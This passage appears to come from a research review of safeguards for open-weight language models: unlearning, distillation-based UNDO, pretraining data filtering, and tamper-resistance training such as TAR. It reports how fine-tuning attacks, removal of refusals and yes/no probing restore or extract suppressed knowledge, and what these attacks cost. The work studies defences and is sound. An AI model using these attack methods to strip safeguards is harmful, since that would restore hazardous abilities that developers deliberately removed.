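Deeb and Roger's method can't test skills, because a skill like programming can't be divided into unrelated facts. Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, ran their Perl experiments as part of a broader study of both skills and facts, published in November 2026. They wanted an edit that a developer could apply after discovering a dangerous ability, that would survive fine-tuning and the removal of refusals, and that wouldn't damage related skills. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

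The experiments used only harmless subjects: 159 geography facts, the directors of invented films, topics such as Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland, and programming in Perl. This let the researchers publish their attacks in detail. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose answers, and asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about whether each was correct. When the right answer was on the list, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unaltered model.

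So the refusing models still contained the facts, although an attacker would have gained nothing from this trick. Over all 159 questions, including those where the right answer was missing from the list, the refusing models chose correctly 83.7% of the time, while the small model's own most common answer was right 85.2% of the time.

RMU's results also differed between the two kinds of test. The deepest edits cut the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%, but the models' answers to yes-or-no questions still identified the true answer for every fact tested. All 24 RMU settings in this experiment also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed.

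The researchers again found a split between naming an answer and recognising it, this time with a defence called DDO, which is meant to mislead attackers about where refusal is located in the network. Five models passed the initial checks, and an attack removed almost all refusals from each. Afterwards, the models named the right film director at most 46% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for undefended models, but still picked the director out of four candidates at least 94% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers kept only attacks that left recognition above 90% and tested naming and recognition on different films.

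**Damage to neighbouring skills.** Proud and Fram measured Perl ability by running the model's programs. With RMU applied to all 36 layers, performance declined slowly for more than 360 updates, then fell from 45.5% of problems solved to 11.4% within six updates. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop in time. RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representation of the forget domain, caused sharp drops within a single update, and continuing it lowered the model's Bash performance by 20 to 25 percentage points. The probability the model gave to correct Perl code was an unreliable warning sign, because the same probability could accompany very different numbers of working programs.

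Adding Bash to the retain text didn't help either. In each of five new runs with all layers, Bash performance fell below the limit before Perl reached its target.

When edits were confined to a single layer, all five runs reached the Perl target without breaking the limits on side effects, while wider edits did so in at most two runs out of five. But the target was modest, a loss of just over half of the original Perl performance, and the researchers chose each stopping point afterwards from saved versions of the model. Fine-tuning on 8 examples then restored at least half of what each of the five models had lost. For instance, a model that began by solving 94% of the problems might fall to about 41% after unlearning and recover to at least 68%.

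**Changes that vanished on saving.** Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in bf16, a much less precise 16-bit format. Near 0.0123, for example, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases a change of less than half that gap. Changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight may be lost this way. In two sets of Perl runs, the effect of unlearning on the probability of correct code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than during training. A developer who tests only the 32-bit version could therefore release a model that has forgotten much less than the version tested.

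Rounding can also undo most of a weak attack. The gentlest attack on an unlearned model lost 82% of its gains when the model was rounded to 16 bits. Stronger attacks kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding does not protect against them.

Proud and Fram also tried four methods that search for the particular weights or features holding a fact before editing them. None was clearly better than editing without this search. In the most informative test, which used film facts, the targeted method lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged knowledge of other films. Untargeted RMU lowered it by about 70 percentage points, but the researchers hadn't checked RMU's side effects after a drop that large. Another method, PISCES, held up better than RMU against attempts to restore the facts, but so did several edits to features chosen at random.

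Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model can't yet justify an open-weight release on its own. The evidence for this is good for the methods and model sizes they tested, but less certain for frontier models and for long technical procedures, where breaking a few steps might be enough to make the whole procedure fail. Larger models could also be harder to edit cleanly.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

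Lee and colleagues first asked whether any amount of fine-tuning could make a model forget. They trained a small model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone to serve as the ideal, since it had never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held something useful for Korean.

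A network that started from random weights did not have this advantage. After the researchers trained it to copy the English-only model, it relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what appears in the teacher's outputs, so it tends not to acquire the teacher's suppressed knowledge.

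In practice a developer has no ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues used models that had been through ordinary unlearning as teachers. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods on the Korean task and on an arithmetic task, in which the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. On both tasks the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

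The teacher has to be good, though. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy in addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best teacher, and its student was less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a student that copied all the outputs of a badly over-unlearned teacher inherited its general loss of ability and still didn't unlearn effectively.

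Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model partially and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · *N*

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α (unrelated to the constant in RMU) sets how much of the old weights to discard. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1 the student starts from scratch. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

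The saving in compute may be smaller than this. The 60% to 80% figure is based on training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher model, which adds roughly a third to the computation. Distillation would therefore take about 80% to 107% of the computation needed for retraining.

The attacks in these tests were fairly demanding for such small models. In the Korean test, each attack ran for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens, and the researchers reported whichever of ten settings worked best for the attacker at each point. Even so, an attack of that length used only about 1% as much computation as UNDO. The asymmetry ratio would reach 1 only if full recovery needed about 75 to 100 times as much training as that attack.

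UNDO was less impressive on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and usefulness about as well. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, because they could use only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. The small models had needed 20% to 35% of theirs for comparable resistance. When the researchers damaged Gemma as heavily as the small models, its MMLU score after repair was 25%, no better than guessing.

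If Gemma needed the same share, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. At $3.30 per exaFLOP, that would cost roughly $16,000 to $28,000 for 2 billion weights, not counting the teacher. Most AI companies could easily pay this, but the cost grows with model size and the amount of data. For a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, UNDO might cost $60 million or more.

Whether UNDO is worth the compute depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. A developer who plans ahead can filter the data with a small fraction of the compute and get about the same resistance. If the problem is discovered only after pretraining, UNDO may take somewhat less compute than starting again, and it avoids having to label the whole dataset. UNDO is most useful to a company that already planned to distil its model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The company can unlearn the dangerous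 subject first with little extra compute, and the dangerous knowledge should then be much harder to restore than after RMU alone.

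## Filtering the training data

If data filtering keeps a dangerous subject out of pretraining, the model learns little about it, and the developer may not need unlearning later. Filtering has so far withstood fine-tuning better than refusal training or unlearning. But an attacker with the right texts can still teach the model the subject, and this takes little compute at the model sizes researchers have tested.

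### A keyword list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* describes a complete filter of this kind and its effect on models trained on the filtered data. Researchers from the open-model group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted a model that knew as little as possible of the biology in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge introduced along with RMU. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as containing such knowledge.

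Their filter begins with a list of keywords. A language model with 70 billion weights read 15,231 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The researchers kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Software then searched every document in the training data for these terms. Over 90% contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.

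In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of those it flagged were on the target subject. The researchers therefore trained a small language model as a classifier to review the flagged documents. Its training examples included hazardous papers rewritten as lectures, exams and news articles, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in any of these forms. The classifier estimates the probability that a passage contains the unwanted knowledge, and the filter drops the whole document if any passage scores above about 1%. The threshold is this low to avoid missing anything, so the filter also removes a lot of harmless biology.

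The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included many scientific papers. They left one model's data unfiltered. For another, the *strong filter* dropped every document that the keyword list flagged, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of those in the richer mixture. The *weak filter* treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the richer mixture, where it dropped 5% of documents. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

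### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat chance on WMDP without the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question. The researchers left those 405 out. They also used a second format, in which software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The model never sees the four options together, so it is harder to succeed by elimination. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

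| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In the multiple-choice format, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This could be real knowledge that slipped through the filter or just skill at multiple-choice tests. Having seen fewer questions of this type doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each.

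The filters did little damage to general knowledge, as the strong one lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak one hardly changed it. However, even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of hazardous biology. The team stopped training it once it answered about half of the full WMDP biology test correctly, whereas Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scores 72%. Filtering might leave more of this knowledge in a model that learns more from each document.

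### Had the models recovered after 10,000 steps?

The researchers tested how long the effect of the filtering would last by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Published descriptions of the outcome conflict. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, which suggests that the models had regained it by the end. A University of Oxford announcement (2025) quotes Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, as saying that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

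In the team's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, all the models improved with fine-tuning, which shows that the filtered ones could acquire the knowledge. But after 300 million tokens they were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model, so they had not fully recovered. The unfiltered model had also improved during fine-tuning, so a filtered model could match the unfiltered model's original score and still trail it. A reader who used that original score as the standard might reasonably say that the filtered model had recovered.

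Filtering still holds up much better than safeguards added after pretraining. The team compared it with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on a dangerous subject, and found that circuit breaking collapsed after a small amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which could remove a safeguard by accident, left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. The team described its aim as "tamper-resistance" rather than "tamper-robustness" because it didn't expect a filter to survive unlimited training on good data.

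The attack took very little computing. Maiwald and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs took roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips, a newer version of the H100. They estimate that a single full run takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. This agrees fairly well with an estimate based on arithmetic, since a run uses 12.6 exaFLOPs, which would cost about $42 at $3.30 each. The $50 run restored the models only partially. Running the attack for twice as long would still cost only about $100, but the extra training might repeat the same papers to little effect.

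### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only a few sentences in it matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens instead. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while leaving biology intact. Only about 23% of their documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping them therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left many short medical passages in the training data.

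Because billions of tokens cannot be labelled by hand, the researchers started with an existing tool that breaks down a larger model's activations into features, each with a short description. They selected 600 features that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated any of the features, so that the whole of a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be labelled medical. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier of 224 million weights, small enough to run on all the training data. For a model of 1.8 billion weights, running the classifier would take very roughly 4% to 8% as much arithmetic as the training. That share shrinks for larger models if the classifier stays the same size.

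They then tried two ways of treating the medical tokens. With *loss masking*, the model still reads these tokens but never learns to predict them. With *removal*, the model doesn't learn to predict the tokens either, and it can't read them because a blank marker replaces each one.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text:

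slowdown = *C*_f / *C*_u, where *L*_u(*C*_u) = *L*_f(*C*_f)

Here *C*_f is the compute spent on the filtered model, and *L*_f is its loss on medical text. *C*_u is the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss. If a filtered model trained with 70 units of compute has the same loss as an unfiltered one trained with 0.01 units, the slowdown is 7,000.

For models with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents. The larger figure appears to involve some extrapolation. If the researchers followed the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, their smallest model, with 61 million weights, used about 1/890 as much compute as the largest. They would have had to extend the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest model's compute to get a 7,000-fold slowdown.

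Other tests clearly show that the effect was large. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other sciences. After token filtering, their written answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. For example, one model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and another answered a question about how to tell a cold from Covid by discussing low temperatures.

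The slowdown measures how little the model learned, not how hard it is to teach later. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model, the differences between safeguards were much smaller. Token removal, which had slowed learning 7,000-fold, took only 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, an unlearning method that takes minutes to apply. Loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many.

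The 1.5-fold advantage of document filtering also looks weak next to the results of *Deep Ignorance*, whose document filter outlasted safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. The studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why. *Deep Ignorance* targeted a narrow part of biology and removed anything remotely suspicious, while Rathi and Radford targeted all of clinical medicine and set their classifiers to balance missed text against wrongly removed text. *Deep Ignorance* also measured success with a biology quiz, whereas Rathi and Radford used the loss on medical text.

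Filtering also depends on an accurate classifier and an early start. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. When filtering began 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

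### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion weights

Protein models treat each of a protein's building blocks as a token, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually release the models' weights. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, chose data filtering as the safeguard. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported how durable this kind of filtering is.

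Researchers trained models of five sizes on about 50 million protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter also removed proteins that resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences. They then tested the models on filling in hidden parts of proteins and predicting how mutations would change a protein's function.

Filtering hurt larger models more. Removing only the viral proteins raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest, while the loss on other proteins hardly changed at any size. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the total increase in the largest model. In the mutation test, they were the only family on which the researchers were confident that filtering had hurt performance.

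The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filters had removed. The table shows how much fine-tuning the models trained with the widest filter needed to match unfiltered models at filling in missing parts of proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Performance on this group took the longest to recover. The last column is calculated from the reported compute and the 315 billion tokens used to pretrain each model.

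| Weights | ExaFLOPs to recover | Cost at $4 per chip-hour | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | 0.04% or less |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–$1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The models' performance on proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists recovered faster. For the model with 650 million weights, this took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning, which cost about $4 to $6. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap it closed.

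These figures come from one training run per model and a single model design. The researchers tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the weights, so attacks that need fewer resources may exist. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody yet knows how that skill relates to the ability to cause harm.

### Are larger models harder to restore?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering removes more from larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but the two studies differ on how model size affects an attacker's effort to restore what was removed. In Rathi and Radford's study, larger models caught up after fine-tuning that used a smaller share of their pretraining compute. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens, which the researchers describe as contrary to the earlier finding.

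Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams pretrained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, roughly in proportion to their size, which is the most efficient way to use a fixed amount of compute. A model with ten times as many weights was trained on roughly ten times as many tokens and used about a hundred times as much compute. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, 315 billion, so the share needed for recovery rises whenever the number of recovery tokens rises.

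The protein results show how much this matters. The model with 650 million weights was 4.3 times as large as the one with 150 million and needed 2.3 to 4 times as many tokens to recover, which was a larger share of its pretraining tokens. If the larger model had also read 4.3 times as much in pretraining and still needed the same number of tokens to recover, that share would have fallen by 8% to 46%, in line with Rathi and Radford. This estimate is rough because longer pretraining also widens the gap that the attacker has to close. In the larger model, the gap grew at every point the researchers checked.

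The share clearly rose with model size up to 650 million weights, but it may have levelled off after that. The team checked the largest model's recovery at just four points, and the resulting range of 0.25% to 0.42% contains the whole range for the next size down. Rathi and Radford searched for the best attack settings for each model, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same settings for every size. If those settings suited small models better, the attack would look harder on large models than it is.

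An attacker has to pay the absolute cost, whatever share of the pretraining cost it represents. That cost rose by a factor of three to six between models of 650 million and 3 billion weights, roughly in line with model size. If this continued, restoring a model of 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. That figure is a guess far beyond the tested range, but it illustrates why Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The cost would still be very small compared with that of pretraining.

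Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering could become less effective again at larger model sizes. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied later.

### Where the attacker gets the data

Getting the right data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than getting the computing power. According to *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a good collection of texts. The researchers base this on the cost of developing WMDP, including its test questions. They expect dangerous texts to be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless ones, but they don't know how much effort an attacker would need to make fine-tuning work.

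One of their experiments suggests that the quality of the attacker's text matters. They repeated the attack with 80,000 documents that their filter had removed, choosing those the classifier rated most suspicious. The models learned less from these than from the same number of tokens of expert-selected papers. An attacker who searched the web for anything on the subject might therefore need more text than the headline figures indicate.

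Most protein data are public, but Maiwald and colleagues argue that restricting access to some of the data could help, because their models didn't generalise well from one viral family to another. Filtering out only some families had little effect on performance on the others. An attacker interested in a particular family would therefore probably need sequences from that family.

A filtered model can partly recover the lost ability without training on the kind of data that was excluded. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and an unfiltered model without this fine-tuning in predicting the effects of viral mutations. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed only 33%. Controls on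 viral data would slow an attacker down but not prevent every improvement.

### Two worked ratios

The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 chips, which is 2,880 chip-hours. A fine-tuning run against the filtered model took about 10. If an hour on an H100 counts the same as an hour on an H200, and the data are free for both sides, the asymmetry ratio is

10 / 2,880 ≈ 0.0035

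The attack would have to run 288 times as long, on about 88 billion tokens, to bring the ratio up to 1.

The paper reports that filtering added 0.83% to the arithmetic of training, or about 262 exaFLOPs on top of 31,400. Measured in chip-hours, filtering added much more, about 18% on top of the 15,632 used for training. At the speed the chips reached in training, 262 exaFLOPs would have taken only about 130 chip-hours. The chips were probably idle or underused for most of the filtering run, perhaps because ordinary processors were searching for keywords. A better-organised run could use far fewer chip-hours.

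The ratio therefore depends on the unit, and even more on when the developer decides to filter.

| What counts as installation | Installation | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering run | 2,880 chip-hours | 10 chip-hours | 0.0035 |
| Arithmetic for building and running the filter | 262 exaFLOPs | 12.6 exaFLOPs | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic for running an existing filter | 77 exaFLOPs | 12.6 exaFLOPs | 0.16 |
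| Filtering run plus a second pretraining run | 18,500 chip-hours | 10 chip-hours | 0.0005 |

The third row applies to a developer who can reuse a filter and so avoid preparing the classifier again, which took about 70% of the computation. The last row applies to a developer who discovers the problem only after pretraining and has to start again. The ratios are approximate, because the attack did not achieve full recovery, which would take more computation, and a better attack could take less.

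Including the cost of data could push the ratio above 1. Suppose a suitable collection of texts costs $20,000 and a chip-hour costs $4, so the filtering run costs about $11,500. If only the attacker has to pay for the texts, the ratio is about 1.7. But the developer also needed labelled papers to build the keyword list and the classifier, and if both sides pay $20,000, the ratio falls to about 0.64. If the attacker can download a collection that someone else made, the ratio drops back to about 0.004. For filtering, the scarcity of good data could therefore affect the ratio far more than the cost of computing.

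For the largest protein model, the calculation starts from pretraining. With 3 billion weights and 315 billion tokens, that comes to about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or roughly $19,000. Recovery took 14 to 24, which gives

14 / 5,700 ≈ 0.0025 to 24 / 5,700 ≈ 0.0042

This counts the whole pretraining run as the cost of the safeguard, which is right only if the developer has to retrain an existing model. A developer who filters from the start would have paid for pretraining anyway. Maiwald and colleagues identified viral proteins mainly from labels in public databases and then searched for similar sequences to build their widest filter. They don't report what this cost, but it was probably a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. If it was less than the $47 to $79 needed for recovery, the ratio for a planned filter would be above 1. The model still wouldn't be safe, because recovery would take an attacker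 less than $80 of computing.

### Knowledge in the prompt, and bad behaviour

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 difficult questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This was an easy test because the model always received exactly the right text. A real user would have to find that text, though a model connected to a search engine may be able to find it for them.

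The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. The team suggests that a provider could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model draw on it only for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model that had never learned the subject. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, since users can connect the model to whatever they like.

Other defences can cover some of this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking added resisted answering even when given the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when a model was fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract supplied. Filtering may also protect less against fine-tuning than these experiments suggest, since later theoretical work found that rescaling a filtered model's weights can erase its advantage.

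Teaching the models falsehoods didn't help. The researchers rewrote the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixed them into the last stage of training, hoping the models would learn those instead. This slowed some attacks slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering and refusal training can work well together, depending on the filter. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think a filtered model only has to learn to refuse when a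 subject is unfamiliar, which is fairly easy. The same models had trouble telling one medical field from another, so a developer probably couldn't train them to refuse questions about one filtered subject while answering questions about a closely related one.

Filtering seems to be a poor defence against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested two models that another group had trained, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model scored 0.56 for harmful compliance and the unfiltered one 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attackers only put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.67. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents,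 but not for attitudes such as a willingness to help with anything, which a model can learn from very little data.

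## Training models to resist later fine-tuning

A model trained on little text about a dangerous subject is slow to learn it later. Data filtering produces this slowness as a side effect, but some researchers aim for it directly, training a model so that any later fine-tuning on the subject works poorly. Their methods have done well in the researchers' own tests but much worse when outsiders chose the attacks. The largest recent gain is a 20-fold increase in the text an attacker needs, but the model is so small that the attack still costs only a few cents.

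### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They wanted a model that stays good at its intended tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". Removing the safeguard would then take as many resources as training an equivalent model.

They measured progress towards this aim by comparing the released model with a network of random weights. For an attacker with *n* training examples,

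advantage(*n*) = best score from fine-tuning the released model − best score from training the random network

Both scores come from the same examples and the same number of attempts. If the advantage is zero or negative, the pretraining no longer helps the attacker. For attackers with plenty of data, the researchers proposed comparing the compute needed to reach a given score, but they tested only the measure for attackers with little data.

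One experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The researchers wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but to be hard to train to recognise gender. They replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a network starting from random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, and pretraining would give almost no advantage for the method to remove. In each of 50,000 training rounds, they simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and then adjusted the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to respond to further training in a particular way.

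Attackers then tried 50 combinations of settings against the finished model. They did about as badly as with a random network, however many examples they had. Training against simulated attacks of 16 steps was enough to produce this resistance, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. An older method that tried to remove the information without simulating fine-tuning had no visible effect.

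The result was striking for a small experiment, but it doesn't show that removing the safeguard takes more work than installing it. The developer ran 800,000 simulated steps (16 in each of 50,000 rounds), while an attacker's whole search took at most 50,000 steps. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. Henderson and colleagues expected that an attacker could get around the safeguard by resetting parts of the network, but would lose some of the value of the pretraining.

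### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a modern chatbot-sized model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training.
2. An inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, as an attacker would. In one set of runs, each simulated attack lasted 64 steps.
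3. An outer loop measures how far the attack succeeded and calculates which changes to the copy's weights would have made it fail.
4. The outer loop makes those changes to the original weights, together with others that protect general ability. The software then simulates a new attack and repeats the process, 750 times in the same runs.

An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affects the result through every step of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the weights, so the outer loop can apply the corrections computed for the attacked copy directly to the original.

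The training minimises

λ_TR · *L*_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ)

where the first term is an average over simulated attacks. Here θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after an attack. *L*_TR is low when the attack has failed, and the two λ constants set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The retain loss, averaged over ordinary text *x*, is

*L*_retain(θ) = *L*_LM(θ, *x*) + ‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*_θ₀(*x*)‖²

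*L*_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The other part penalises changes in the activations, *h*, from those of the model after step 1, whose weights are θ₀.

The choice of *L*_TR mattered a lot. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a large model, the loss exploded during the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell quickly, so an attacker who trained for slightly longer would have succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore rewarded high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions. If only four tokens were possible, the entropy would be 1.39 with all four equally likely, but only 0.17 with one at 97% and the others at 1% each. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

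The table shows results from the 2025 conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. General knowledge is the score on MMLU excluding the subject in question, and hazardous knowledge is the score on WMDP. The attack results are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25% throughout.

| Subject | General knowledge, without → with TAR | Hazardous knowledge, no safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks |
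|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

TAR held up far better than RMU, which lost most of its effect, but TAR made the model much less useful even before any attack. In the biosecurity test, the model's general-knowledge score fell by 12.6 points, about 30% of its margin above random guessing. *TamperBench* later measured an even larger loss on a harder exam.

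The averages also don't show how well the strongest attack worked. The average could be 35.2% even if one attack had restored the full 70.5% and the other 25 had left the model at about 34%.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper, from 2024, said that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It described 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long, and concluded that tamper resistance was "a tractable problem". The 2025 version changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and described 26 attacks. It also lowered its example of a reasonable limit on the attacker's effort from between 1,000 and 5,000 steps to 500, and concluded that progress on the problem was possible.

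The tests seem to have become harder between the versions. Tamirisa and colleagues first reported average biosecurity scores after attack of 60.1% and 57.2% for two of the methods they compared with TAR. In the later version, these scores rose to 65.8% and 66.0%, so the attacks were restoring more of the knowledge.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), researchers at Princeton and Google, retested two recent defences, including TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that durability is difficult to measure and that small flaws in a test can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. According to Glarou and Jaggi, the defences lost a substantial part of their reported durability under stronger fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later largely defeated TAR in about 66 steps, which is consistent with these findings.

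Other defences have the same problem as TAR. Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, according to Casper and colleagues, who know of no outside test in which a defence lasted beyond around several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units. At 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps, which is close to the outside result. For TAR, though, both figures are in steps, so the units don't explain the drop from thousands to hundreds.

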